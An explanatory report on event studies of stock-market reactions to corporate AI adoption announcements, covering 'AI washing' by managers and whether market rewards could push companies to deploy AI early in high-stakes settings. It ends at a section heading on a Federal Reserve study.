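# Market rewards for announcing AI adoption and pressure to deploy before systems are safe

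## What is an announcement return, and how could it affect when an AI system is put to use?

Companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange regularly tell investors about their plans for artificial intelligence (AI), such as that they have bought a system, hired people to build one, or will soon put one in front of customers. Investors then revise their view of what the company is worth, and trade. The announcement return is the resulting change in the share price, minus the movement of the market as a whole over the same period. If share prices rise on news that a company will use AI, managers may respond by putting a system to use before anyone has shown that it works. At a company that sells shirts, this would put little at risk beyond investors' money, but in a hospital, a car or a security checkpoint it would expose patients, passengers and passers-by to a risk they never agreed to.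 Whether this happens is hard to establish, because it requires evidence about both stock markets and decisions inside firms that outsiders rarely see.

### Measuring the return

The event study is the standard tool for measuring announcement returns. In *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, MacKinlay (1997) traces the method to a 1933 paper on 95 stock splits and its present form to work from the late 1960s.

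A study of announcement returns starts by fixing the announcement date, which Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, define as the day the market first learns the news. They advise keeping the window of days around it as short as possible. Every extra day adds price movements unrelated to the announcement. Many studies use a three-day window that runs from the day before the announcement, in case the news leaked, to the day after, because firms often publish once the exchange has closed.

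Next the researcher estimates how the share normally behaves. In the usual version, the market model, the return of share *i* on day *t* is

$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $R_{mt}$ is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500, $\beta_i$ is how far the share tends to move when the index moves by 1%, $\alpha_i$ is the share's average return on days when the index doesn't move, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remainder. The researcher estimates $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ from earlier trading days (120 or 250 in MacKinlay's illustrations), excluding the event window so that the announcement cannot distort the estimate of normal behaviour. The fitted line then gives a predicted return for each day in the window. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one, and the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR, is the sum of the abnormal returns over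 the window.

For a share with an $\alpha$ of zero and a $\beta$ of 1.25, the model predicts a rise of 1% on a day when the index rises 0.8%. If the company announces an AI product that day and its share rises 3%, the abnormal return is 2%. The same calculation gives the abnormal return for each of the neighbouring days.

| Day | Index | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
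| Day before | −0.4% | −0.5% | −0.2% | +0.3% |
| Announcement | +0.8% | +1.0% | +3.0% | +2.0% |
| Day after | +0.4% | +0.5% | +0.1% | −0.4% |
| Sum (CAR) | | | | +1.9% |

For a company worth 10 billion dollars, that is roughly 190 million dollars of extra market value in three days.

One firm's CAR of 1.9% is weak evidence that the announcement affected its share price. Suppose the share's abnormal return ordinarily varies with a standard deviation of 2% a day. Over three days the standard deviation is 2% × √3, or about 3.5%, so a 1.9% move is well within normal variation. Averaging over many firms reduces this noise. If 100 such firms make similar announcements at unrelated times and their CARs average 1.9%, the standard error of that average is 3.5% ÷ √100, or 0.35%. The average is then more than five standard errors from zero, and about two is usually enough for statistical significance.

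MacKinlay's example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Index. When earnings beat forecasts by more than 2.5%, the average abnormal return on the announcement day was 0.965%, over nine times its standard error. When earnings were close to forecast, the average was −0.09%, indistinguishable from zero.

Detecting a small effect takes many events. MacKinlay calculates that with a standard deviation of 2% and a true effect of 0.5%, a study of 20 firms would detect the effect only one time in five, and it would take more than 60 firms to have an even chance of detecting it. If the standard deviation is 4%, as it may be over several days, even a study of 200 firms would have only a 42% chance. So a study of a few dozen AI announcements that finds "no significant effect" may well have missed a real one.

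### Where the method goes wrong

The subtraction removes only the general movement of the market. If a company presents its AI plan together with its quarterly results, the abnormal return reflects both pieces of news, and no calculation can separate their effects. Researchers mostly handle this by dropping such cases. Chen (2026), in *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market*, an undergraduate thesis with an unusually explicit method, discards every announcement within seven days of the firm's latest financial report. The drawback is that the sample loses firms that talk about AI mainly when they report earnings.

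News also leaks before it is announced. In MacKinlay's earnings sample, the CAR of the good-news firms had reached 1.0% by the day before the announcement, slightly more than the announcement day itself added. A window that opens on the announcement day misses that earlier rise. Chen tries to limit the problem by cross-checking news reports, company websites and WeChat accounts and using the earliest date that can be confirmed. But a rise before the announcement does not prove a leak. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, re-examined the rise that precedes a company's entry into the S&P 500, which is often read as a sign of early trading on the news. They found that it disappears once the comparison allows for risks that these firms share. Even without a leak, investors' expectations can hide an effect. If investors already think an AI plan worth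 5% of the company's value is 80% likely, confirming it moves the price by only about 1%.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu also raise a more basic objection, that the predicted return comes from a model that is almost certainly wrong somewhere. The model's error is tiny compared with the effect when returns are measured over a day or two and announcements are scattered at random through the calendar, but it matters a great deal when events fall in turbulent markets. They reworked a well-known study of politically connected firms during the 2008 financial crisis, when the market moved by more than 6% on several of the event days. The firms' apparently large gains disappeared under synthetic control, a method that compares the firms with a portfolio of other shares whose past returns match theirs.

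AI announcements cluster in time. Chen's sample starts in February 2025 because Chinese companies had announced little before then and suddenly began announcing a lot. If technology shares as a group rise in the same weeks, a model that contains only the general index will include part of that rise in the estimated effect of the announcements. Firms that announce in the same week also share the same shocks, so a hundred announcements in a single month provide much less information than the √100 in the calculation above implies.

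To find out whether a reward lasts, researchers often turn to the buy-and-hold abnormal return, or BHAR. This is the return from buying a share and keeping it for months, less the return on a benchmark over the same time:

$$\text{BHAR}_i = \prod_{t}(1+R_{it}) - \prod_{t}(1+R_{bt})$$

where $R_{bt}$ is the benchmark's return in each period. A share that gains 12% in a year when its benchmark gains 8% has a BHAR of 4%. Small errors pile up over such stretches. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu give the case of a $\beta$ that is off by 0.1: with a market that earns 6% a year above the safe rate, the estimate drifts by 1.8 percentage points in three years without any event at all. Volatility causes separate trouble. A share that gains 10% one month and loses 10% the next has an average return of zero, but its holder is 1% poorer, while the holder of an index that stood still has lost nothing. Measured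 as compound growth, then, a comparison of jumpy single shares with a smooth index can show a loss where the announcement did nothing. Findings about what happens to AI announcers over a year deserve a good deal less confidence than findings about three days.

Researchers also have to decide which announcements count. Chen had two language models label each text by whether the AI was built in-house or bought, and whether adoption was completed, in development or only planned. Chen then settled disagreements by hand and kept 104 events that described concrete adoption. This is a sensible way to study how much investors value adoption, but it excludes the vague and purely forward-looking statements needed to test whether investors reward empty talk.

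We also can't tell from a CAR whether the price was right. MacKinlay's case for the method assumes "rationality in the marketplace", so that prices promptly reflect what an event is worth. If investors were carried away or misled, the 1.9% measures their mistake. This may hardly matter for a manager's incentives, because a manager who sells shares this week gets this week's price even if it is wrong.

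### Announcing, buying, building and deploying

In a press release about AI, a company may announce that it plans to use a system, has bought one from a supplier, has built one itself, or has deployed one, meaning that it has put the system to use on real customers, patients or traffic. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definitions of two relevant roles. A "provider" develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. If a hospital chain buys a diagnostic program from a software firm, the software firm is the provider and the hospital chain is the deployer. Either company may issue the press release, and the software firm's shares may rise even though the hospital chain's doctors are the ones who rely on the program.

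What companies say about AI can differ greatly from how they use it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) tries to separate deep adoption from hype by using companies' annual filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which materially false statements are illegal. By that measure, 11% of S&P 500 companies had AI deeply integrated into their business processes in 2025, and another 10% used it to produce goods or deliver services.

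Regulators call false or exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing." The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026) describes the SEC's use of the term for companies that allegedly misled investors about their use of advanced AI. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Staff Notice and Consultation 11-348* (2024), guidance from Canada's securities regulators, extends it to "embellished" claims that imply a competitive advantage. A failed plan is not AI washing for that reason alone, and the Canadian guidance allows statements about future use if the company has a reasonable basis for them. The guidance distinguishes current from proposed use, and AI developed in-house from AI supplied by a third party. Another test is whether the information is material, meaning that omitting or misstating it would probably change a reasonable investor's decision to buy, sell or hold. A company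 that claims to use AI "extensively" in a service should be able to explain what it means by AI and show that its use is extensive.

AI washing and unsafe deployment are separate wrongs, and to some extent one makes the other less likely. A company that announces AI it doesn't have can't injure anyone with it, while a company that rushes a real system into use may have described it truthfully.

### Early launch in high-stakes settings

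Early launch means putting a system to use before completing the testing that a careful outsider would require, regardless of how long the firm has spent on it. A firm can therefore launch early even after five years of work on a product, but not if it has tested the product thoroughly, however quickly.

People can disagree about what a careful outsider would require, but governments have written down some answers. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo that binds US federal agencies but not private companies, requires agencies to take several steps before deploying "high-impact" AI. They must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, write an impact assessment, and get a review from someone who took no part in the development. The memo exempts pilots that are small and short, provided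 the agency's chief AI officer has certified them and, where possible, the people affected can opt out. The AI Act likewise does not count temporary real-world testing as putting a system into service if the test meets certain conditions. Selling an unproven system to every hospital in the country is therefore an early launch, while a supervised trial of it in two hospitals is not.

Much of the testing that matters is validation, which means trying a system on real cases or patients like those it will be used on. Developers also use the word for checking and tuning a model while they build it, as the AI Act does in its definition of "validation data". A model can pass this second kind of validation and still fail on patients at a hospital whose data wasn't used to develop it.

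A high-stakes setting is one in which an error can kill or injure someone, or take away their liberty or livelihood, and a refund cannot undo the harm. The federal memo's broader "high-impact" category also includes AI that decides access to housing, insurance and credit, and AI that affects sensitive government information.

### From the share price to the injury

The worry about market rewards is a causal chain with four links:

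1. Share prices reward AI announcements.
2. Managers care about those prices.
3. They launch systems sooner as a result.
4. Systems launched sooner do more harm.

An event study can measure only the market's reward for an announcement. Investors might reward AI news on average without rewarding unsupported claims, so the two need separate tests. Managers plausibly watch the share price when they are paid in shares or need to raise money. How much this affects their decisions depends on how long they expect to hold those shares and on what investors can see.

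The hardest step to show is that managers who care about the share price launch sooner because of it. A company whose shares rise on the day of the press release could leave the system in the laboratory for years, in which case investors have rewarded only an announcement and nobody is in danger. For the share price to hasten a launch, investors have to reward the launch itself, or the announcement has to commit managers to a date that they are then reluctant to miss. Companies also hurry for reasons that have little to do with shareholders, such as a close rival, a large customer who is waiting, or the engineers' sincere belief that the system is ready. A convincing test would compare firms that make much the same product but differ in how exposed they are to the stock market, such as listed and privately owned makers of the same kind of medical device, although even those firms will usually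 differ in size, money and experience.

Launching a system earlier can reduce harm. If it outperforms the doctor or driver it replaces, it prevents injuries from its first day, and during each extra month of testing, people suffer injuries it would have prevented. An early launch does damage when the skipped tests would have caught a fault that makes the system worse than what people relied on before. Failures have to be compared per patient treated or per mile driven. Raw counts can mislead because a product released a year earlier has had an extra year in which to fail.

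## Do share prices rise when companies announce AI adoption?

On average, share prices barely move when companies announce AI adoption. The largest event study, which covers European companies, found a small fall, and a British study found a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Studies of one narrow kind of announcement, such as a new customer-service chatbot, found the clearest gains. Some shares do jump on AI news, and companies that sell the hardware AI runs on have recently done far better than the companies that buy it.

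### Europe and Britain

In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026) gathered 526 AI-related announcements made from 2015 to 2024 by companies in the STOXX Europe 600, a broad index of European shares. The average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) over three days was −0.176%, a loss of about $18 million for a company worth $10 billion.

The result is statistically significant. With 526 independent announcements, an average fall of 0.176% is two standard errors from zero only if the three-day CARs have a standard deviation of about 2% or less. That is plausible for big, steady companies, but AI announcements cluster in time, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. At a standard deviation of 2%, the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a fall of roughly a third of a percent, which is hard to reconcile with a general reward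 for announcing AI adoption.

Keil and colleagues, who presented the study at a conference in January 2026, also compared reactions to different kinds of announcements. Reactions were less negative, though not necessarily positive, when the company named a specific AI technology, worked with an AI specialist, or made its announcement after the release of ChatGPT. References to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference.

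*The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* (Kurter and Bhatti, 2025) examined 138 announcements from 2019 to 2023 by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. The average abnormal return on the announcement day was +0.114%, which was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to show whether there is a small reward. If abnormal returns vary by about 1.5% a day, the standard error is 0.13%, so the result is consistent with either a true gain of 0.3% or a slight loss, but an average gain of 1% is very unlikely.

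In the British sample, early adopters and companies with high credit ratings lost value, and larger companies had lower returns than smaller ones. Kurter and Bhatti read the losses of early adopters as tentative evidence that companies benefit from waiting until others have made the expensive mistakes.

### Older and narrower samples

The most negative estimate, and one of the earliest, comes from *Impact of artificial intelligence investment on firm value* (Lui, Lee and Ngai, 2022), which examined 119 announcements of AI investment by 62 listed companies, all made before ChatGPT was released. Share prices fell by 1.77% on the day of the announcement, ten times the three-day fall in the European study. The falls were larger for companies outside manufacturing and for those with weak information technology or low credit ratings.

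The AI projects alone probably did not lose enough money to explain a 1.77% fall in share prices. A company worth 10 billion dollars that spends 50 million on a useless system loses 0.5% of its value, and it would have to waste 177 million to lose 1.77%. Either many of the companies were small compared with their projects, or investors took the announcements as a sign of some other weakness, or other news moved the shares on the same days. The study is useful as history because it set the expectation that investors dislike AI spending, but its average is a poor guide to how an announcement affects share prices now.

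Researchers who looked at particular uses of AI found milder and often positive reactions. Darima Fotheringham and Michael Wiles studied 153 announcements of customer-service chatbots over four years starting in 2016 (Texas Tech University, 2023). The average abnormal return was +0.22%, and companies that sell to other businesses had more to gain than those that sell to consumers. Investors can estimate the cost that a chatbot replaces, which may make it easier to value than a vague "AI strategy".

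*The impact of artificial intelligence adoption for business-to-business marketing on shareholder reaction* (Zhan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) paired 87 US-listed companies that adopted AI to market to other businesses between 2011 and 2020 with 87 similar companies that did not. The adopters earned higher returns, particularly in turbulent industries and where their customer base was simple. Matching removes much of the effect of industry-wide changes, but not the effect of differences the researchers don't observe, such as better management.

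Investors responded less favorably to new products that used AI. *The effect of marketing department power on investor responses to announcements* (Padigar, Pupovac and colleagues, 2022) studied companies outside the software industry that built AI into something they sold, and found an average reaction indistinguishable from zero. Investors responded better when the company had a powerful marketing department, perhaps because they trusted it to find buyers.

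### Since ChatGPT

There is little peer-reviewed evidence on US announcements since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Marcin Pietrzak's *A trillion dollars race* (2025) covers SEC filings from January to May 2023 that mention ChatGPT by name. The asset manager Mirova summarises the paper in *A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices*. According to this summary, Pietrzak found 59 such filings among companies in the Russell 3000, an index covering most of the US market by value. In 23 cases, the company's shares had a statistically significant abnormal return on the day of the filing or the day after.

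That is more than the six or so false alarms expected by chance when testing two days for each of 59 reports at the usual 5% level. But companies often use these filings to publish quarterly results, so something other than ChatGPT may have moved the share prices. Some prices also rose while others fell. Chegg, which sells online homework help, lost 25% after its February report and 50% after its May report. The May report warned of ChatGPT's effect on Chegg's business rather than announcing a plan to use AI.

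Only 12 of the 59 reports were positive about ChatGPT. Among those, health care, industrial, information technology and real estate companies had positive abnormal returns, while consumer staples, financial and utility companies had negative ones. With fewer than two reports per sector on average, these results reflect individual companies and are weak evidence about their industries.

Investors had already repriced many companies before those companies announced anything. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, found that a portfolio favouring firms with workforces highly exposed to generative AI gained 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Investors were responding to OpenAI's news rather than the firms' own. An exposed company that then announced an AI plan was partly confirming what investors had already priced in.

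Two student theses add evidence, though neither deserves much weight. Chen studied 104 Chinese announcements from February to August 2025 and found a mean CAR of +4.4% from the announcement day to the fifth trading day after it. The median was only 0.5%, because a minority of shares rose sharply and the rest hardly moved. By day 20 the mean had fallen to 2.3% and was no longer significant, although a simpler model of normal returns, which adjusts only for the general market, still gave a significant 4.1%. In a thesis on Indonesia, *Pengaruh Pengumuman Investasi Artificial Intelligence Terhadap Nilai Pasar Perusahaan*, Cahyadhi (2026) found no significant average return across 107 announcements from 2019 to 2025.

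| Study | Companies and years | Announcements | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keil and colleagues | STOXX Europe 600, 2015–2024 | 526 | −0.176% over three days |
| Kurter and Bhatti | FTSE 100, 2019–2023 | 138 | +0.114% on the day, not significant |
| Lui and colleagues | 62 listed companies, before ChatGPT | 119 | −1.77% on the day |
| Fotheringham and Wiles | Chatbot adopters, four years from 2016 | 153 | +0.22% |
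| Chen (student thesis) | Chinese companies, 2025 | 104 | +4.4% over days 0 to 5, not significant by day 20 |
| Cahyadhi (student thesis) | Indonesian companies, 2019–2025 | 107 | Not significant |

### Company values over months and years

A reward might also build slowly, as investors come to believe in a plan. Basnet, Elias and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the market’s reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, looked for such a reward using the annual reports of 2,615 US companies from 2005 to 2018. They searched the business description in each report for 18 terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". Two team members then read each mention and classed it as actionable (a detailed plan to use the technology), speculative (no clear plan) or irrelevant. A third decided when they disagreed.

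The main measure of value is Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to its book value. A company with a market value of $200 million and a book value of $100 million has a Q of 2. In the 250 cases where a company began to mention AI, its Q rose by about 5% more over the following year than it otherwise would have, after adjusting for size, growth, debt, cash and profitability. The figure was 5.5% for newly introduced actionable plans.

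Basnet and colleagues' results don't establish that investors paid more for a concrete AI plan than for a passing reference to AI. The paper concludes that investors reward concrete plans and ignore other mentions, but its evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. The estimate for irrelevant mentions is 4.7%, the same as for all actionable ones. It is not statistically significant because it is based on only 79 mentions, against 202 actionable ones, which makes it less precise. The estimate for speculative mentions is lower, at 2.1%, but also imprecise.

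These results also do not establish that the announcement raised the share price. Basnet and colleagues found no effect when they ran an event study on the three days around each filing. Annual reports are a poor test, since they contain much other news and investors may have heard about the AI plan months earlier. But over a year, a company can change in many other ways. After a first AI mention, research and development spending rose by 2.2 percentage points as a share of assets, from a sample average of 6%, and patenting also increased, so investors may have been responding to the research.

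In a second comparison, with companies that had not mentioned AI, the estimated difference in Q after three years was 0.3 to 0.5, or 15% to 25% of the sample average. Q had moved in parallel in the two groups beforehand, which makes it less likely that the difference came from an earlier trend. But the comparison does not separate the effect of talking about AI from the effect of adopting it.

Basnet and colleagues also found that companies lost value relative to others when they stayed silent or vague while competitors described actionable plans. If so, a manager could gain by announcing even if announcements bring no reward on average, because silence would make the company look behind. An event study of announcers can't detect this pressure because its sample excludes companies that say nothing.

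More recent data show no slow climb. *Do AI Adoption Signals Predict Company Performance?* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a student project at Carnegie Mellon University with the AI-measurement company Larridin, tested whether signs of AI adoption at about 500 large US companies predicted returns over the four months from 20 January 2026. The signs included Larridin's scores for the companies, and ratings of how concretely each company's annual report described its use of AI. None predicted higher returns once the students allowed for sector, size and earlier growth.

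Larridin sells scores of this kind and presumably wanted them to predict share prices, so its involvement is little reason to doubt the null result. However, the study measured returns only after the scoring date, when the companies had already published most of the information. A share that had jumped on an AI announcement the previous autumn and stayed at that price would show no unusual return. The study is therefore evidence against a delayed reward over those four months, but not against an immediate one.

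The students did find that companies with the most concrete AI disclosures had revenue growth 8 percentage points higher than those with the vaguest. In the half of the sample with complete data, the gap was 6 points and no longer statistically significant. Even if the gap is real, growth might have led to the concrete disclosures, because growing companies have more money to deploy AI and more to write about.

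### Why the results differ

Company size is part of the explanation. An AI project that adds $20 million to a company's value should raise its share price by 10% if the company is worth $200 million, but by only 0.1% if it is worth $20 billion. A study of 500 announcements would struggle to detect a 0.1% rise. The European and British samples come from indices of large companies, so one would expect a near-zero average even if most of the projects were worthwhile.

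The evidence on company size is mixed. Larger companies did worse in Britain, but in Chen's regressions the smallest third of Chinese companies trailed the middle third by 7 to 10 percentage points, although the thesis's abstract reports an advantage for small companies. The evidence on credit ratings is also mixed. Low-rated companies did worse in the study by Lui and colleagues, while in Britain the high-rated ones lost value. Splitting a sample of 119 or 138 announcements leaves only a few dozen in each group, so chance alone can produce contradictions like these.

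The answer also depends on whether the company is buying AI or selling it. An adopter's announcement usually commits it to spending now for an uncertain return, and that spending is revenue for its supplier. In the Carnegie Mellon data, 25 suppliers of AI hardware and infrastructure gained 44.9% on average in four months, even with the five largest AI chip companies left out. Software companies lost 3.8%, companies rich in data lost 3.5%, and businesses built on physical assets gained 1.8%. These figures measure returns over a period rather than reactions to announcements, and the language model that sorted the companies into groups may have had information about which ones had done well. Still, the gap is so wide that any study mixing suppliers with adopters could report a reward that adopters did not receive.

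Companies that adopt AI may have to wait for a return. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* reports a "J-curve" in profitability, with profits dipping before they rise as companies move from no AI to deep adoption. A temporary dip shouldn't lower the share price if investors expect later gains to outweigh it, so a weak reaction suggests that they doubt the gains or are unwilling to wait for them. The purpose of the spending also seems to matter. Laviola, Renzi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence investment announcements and stock prices*, found positive abnormal returns when the motive was economic and the people involved were inside the company, no significant effect when the motive was technological, and both gains and losses when it was social.

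Investors seem to prefer specific announcements to vague ones, as the European study found. Nishant, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of substantive and rhetorical signals in the market reaction to announcements*, compared combinations of features instead of estimating each feature's effect separately. Shareholders reacted badly when a company claimed all three kinds of AI capability the researchers distinguished but did not discuss the risks, so longer lists of capabilities did not reliably bring higher returns.

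Statements about AI in company filings have also become vaguer over time. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, analysed 26,279 passages about AI in the SEC filings of S&P 500 companies. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of passages per filing rose 6.3-fold, but the share describing AI already in use fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Most of the growth was in general or unclear statements, not in plans or trials. If investors discount vague statements, this shift should have lowered average reactions, yet the European reactions became less negative after ChatGPT. Greater enthusiasm for AI may have offset the vagueness, or press announcements may not have become vaguer as filings did.

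The effects of period and country on these results are hard to separate. The Chinese sample has the largest average gain, but it covers seven months of 2025 in which Chinese companies were rushing to adopt new language models. The European sample covers ten years, most of them before ChatGPT. Chen notes that individual investors play an unusually prominent part in the Chinese market, which might make share prices there react more strongly. A European sample from the same seven months would show how much of the difference is due to country.

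Chen's thesis also provides tentative evidence that investors reward deployment itself. By day 20, cumulative abnormal returns were 12 to 15 percentage points higher for announcements of completed adoption than for other announcements, though there was no reliable difference in the first five days. A reward like that could lead companies to launch sooner. However, the estimate comes from 104 events in one unusual market, and companies with finished systems may have been better run.

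### The reward in dollars

The evidence doesn't support the claim that share prices generally rise when companies announce AI adoption. For a company worth 10 billion dollars, the European average implies a loss of about 18 million dollars, the British average implies a statistically uncertain gain of 11 million, and the chatbot study implies a gain of 22 million. A crude average of the three studies, which counts every announcement equally and ignores differences in the periods they measured, is −0.05%, or a loss of 5 million dollars. Including the older study by Lui and colleagues increases the loss to 27 million. If the company's share price normally varies by 2% a day, its market value moves by 200 million dollars on an ordinary day, so an effect of this size would be too small to notice by watching the price.

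These averages may even make AI announcements look better for share prices than they are, because companies choose whether and when to announce, and presumably do so more often when they expect a good reception. A company that announced only because its rivals had might do worse than the average.

The 5% rise in Tobin's Q would be worth far more, 500 million dollars for the same company if its book value stayed the same. But that is a difference over a year, in data that end in 2018, among companies that were also spending more on research, so it doesn't show how much investors reward the announcement itself.

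In the Chinese sample, the mean gain over the first days would be worth 440 million dollars to a 10-billion-dollar company, while the median gain would be worth about 50 million. A manager who hopes to be among the few companies with large gains could have a strong incentive to announce AI adoption even if the typical company gains almost nothing.

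## Do investors reward claims or real investment, and does the reward last?

Share prices rise by a fraction of a percent when managers talk about AI in some detail, and the gain fades within months. Hiring AI staff brings no immediate reward, but in the main US study, companies with more AI staff earned higher returns over the following year. It is less certain that investors reward empty talk, because a study would have to show both that the talk was empty and that the share price rose anyway.

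### Measuring talk and walk

In *AI Washing*, Boyuan Li (2025) compared what managers said about AI with the AI staff their companies employed. The sample covers 721 listed US companies from 2016 to mid-2024, or 20,135 firm-quarters (one company's data for one quarter). Li excluded technology companies because they sell AI. Li also excluded companies with fewer than 100 employees in the data and those that never mentioned AI on an earnings call, the quarterly call in which managers present results to investors.

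"AI talk" comes from the managers' prepared remarks on those calls, not from their answers to analysts. For each year, Li trained a language model on the transcripts to find the 100 terms used most like "AI". ChatGPT then answered eight questions about each passage containing such a term. In the July 2025 draft of the study, Li kept only passages about current AI investment that the company was making itself, without outside partners, and that required employees with AI skills. "AI walk" is the share of a company's jobs whose descriptions on employees' résumés contain at least one of the year's AI terms:

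$$\text{Talk}_{it} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k s_{kt}\, n_{ikt}}{N_{it}} \qquad\qquad \text{Walk}_{it} = 100 \times \frac{A_{it}}{J_{i,t-1}}$$

Here $n_{ikt}$ is how often term *k* occurs in company *i*'s remarks in quarter *t*, $s_{kt}$ is how similar the term is to "AI", and $N_{it}$ is the total number of words. $A_{it}$ is the number of AI jobs, and $J_{i,t-1}$ is the number of jobs with descriptions in the previous quarter.

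Li gives results per standard deviation of each measure, but a standard deviation of talk is much easier to add than one of walk. A standard deviation of talk is 0.051, or about one mention of "AI" in 2,000 words, which a manager can add to a speech in a sentence or two. A standard deviation of walk is AI staff equal to 1.2% of the workforce, while the median company-quarter has 0.04%. In a company with 10,000 employees, those shares equal about 120 and four AI staff.

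The walk measure seems to capture real work. Companies with more AI staff than usual filed more AI patents the next quarter, and those patents were more valuable and more often cited, whereas more talk about AI was followed by slightly fewer patents.

### Does hiring follow talk?

Companies that talk more about AI also employ more AI staff, largely because big, established companies do more of both. When Li compared each company with itself over time, how much it had talked about AI in the previous eight quarters did not predict how many AI staff it had. The standard errors in Li's draft are small enough that an extra standard deviation of talk in any one quarter is unlikely to add more than about two AI staff per 10,000 employees.

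Before 2019, companies that talked more about AI went on to employ more AI staff. After that, the link was much weaker and no longer statistically significant.

In January 2026, Li presented newer results on a poster, also titled *AI Washing*. Li counted companies' talk about AI plans rather than current work, and such talk still did not predict hiring within a company. Li also counted 246 incidents up to mid-2022 in which a company talked about AI and then hired no AI staff for two years. These incidents were concentrated in manufacturing, and smaller companies were more prone to them.

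These incidents are not all false claims. A company can retrain engineers who never update their résumés, or spend on computers rather than people. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) found that growth in capital and research spending among listed US companies came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. That comparison is between companies, so it doesn't contradict Boyuan Li's result, but it suggests that optimism about AI and spending go together among the largest companies.

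### Returns after three days and after a year

In the July 2025 draft, companies that talked about AI one standard deviation more had cumulative abnormal returns 0.25 percentage points higher over the three days around the earnings announcement. The draft's text gives the figure as "0.25 basis point", which would be a hundredth as much, but the table makes sense only in percent, and the poster gives +0.2%. For a company worth $10 billion, the difference is $20 to $25 million, about the same as the average gain in the chatbot study. Having more AI staff was not significantly associated with returns over the three days, perhaps because investors don't learn about a company's hiring from its earnings call.

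All these companies were reporting earnings, so the study compares calls with more and less AI talk rather than AI news with no news. Li adjusts for how far earnings beat expectations, but managers may talk more about AI when they have other good news to share. The draft's table labels the AI talk as coming from the quarter before the return. If that label is correct, the 0.25% isn't an immediate reaction to the talk.

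The evidence that investors reward empty talk is weaker than the headline result suggests. For companies that had no AI staff in any of the next four quarters, the draft's estimates imply a three-day gain of about 0.13%, half the gain for the other companies. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is so imprecise that investors might have rewarded empty talk as much as talk backed by AI staff, or not at all.

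The draft and the poster differ much more over longer periods.

| Effect of one standard deviation | July 2025 draft | January 2026 poster |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of talk counted | Current in-house AI work | Plans for in-house AI work |
| Talk, three days | +0.25% | +0.2% |
| Talk, about a year | +1.4%, or −1.2% if the company had no AI staff in the next four quarters | −1.9% |
| Walk, about a year | +25% | +9.3% |

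In the draft, talk about AI was followed by a loss only at companies without AI staff. That loss is smaller and not statistically significant without controls for things like company size and research spending. In the poster, the gain from talk reverses within a year. The change in definition could explain the difference, since less can still go wrong for a company describing work already under way than for one describing a plan.

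The estimated return to AI staff fell from 25% to 9.3% between the two versions, so the estimate depends heavily on how Li calculates it. The poster is newer and the better source to cite, but it gives no standard errors.

Neither version shows that hiring AI staff caused the higher returns. A thriving company can afford to hire, while a company in trouble may freeze hiring just as its shares fall, which would make its earlier AI talk look like AI washing that the market later punished. Li labels talk as empty using the following year's staffing, which nobody could have known on the day of the call. A 9.3% gain is also surprisingly large, given that any investor could buy résumé data. In the Carnegie Mellon student project, signs of AI adoption did not predict returns over four months of 2026.

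Some professional investors appear to check whether companies that talk about AI also employ AI staff. Li identified 98 funds that invest in companies developing or heavily using AI. More of these funds held a company's shares when it had more AI staff. Slightly more held them when the company talked about AI, but not if it had no AI staff the following year. Funds in general made the same distinction less clearly.

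### CEO pay and share offerings

If managers talk up AI to raise the share price, those who gain most from a higher price should do it more. Li's draft tests this using "delta", which is how much a chief executive's wealth rises when the company's shares rise by 1%. It compares companies in the top fifth for delta with those in the bottom fifth, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Executives in general were talking far more about AI by then, and the San Francisco Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?* reports that the number of sentences mentioning AI on earnings calls rose more than fivefold.

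After ChatGPT's release, talk about AI rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more at the high-delta companies than at the others. Their AI staffing rose by only 0.04 standard deviations more, which is not distinguishable from zero. The two groups had moved in parallel over the previous year, and the gap became clear two quarters after the release.

This is reasonable evidence that pay affects what managers say, but there are other explanations. Delta is measured in dollars, so it tends to be high at large companies and those run by founders, which may have had more reason to respond to ChatGPT. Li adjusts for size, but the top and bottom fifths probably differ in other ways too. The data also end in mid-2024, which may be too early to show any resulting hiring, since recruiting a team takes longer than rewriting a speech.

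A second test, which appears only on the poster, covers companies about to sell new shares, when a higher share price lets them raise more money for the same number of shares. On earnings calls in the week before an offering, companies sharply increased their AI talk without increasing their AI staff. The market's reward for that talk was about seven times larger than at other times.

Seven times 0.2% is 1.4%. A company that sells $500 million of new shares at a price 1.4% higher raises about $7 million more. If its AI claims turn out to have no substance, the buyers have overpaid. The extra money is a much more tangible motive than a small rise in the share price on an ordinary day. But the poster doesn't include the number of offerings or a margin of error, and few earnings calls fall in the week before an offering. Some companies may also have raised the money to pay for the AI projects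 they described.

### A Federal Reserve study finds no reward for buzzwords

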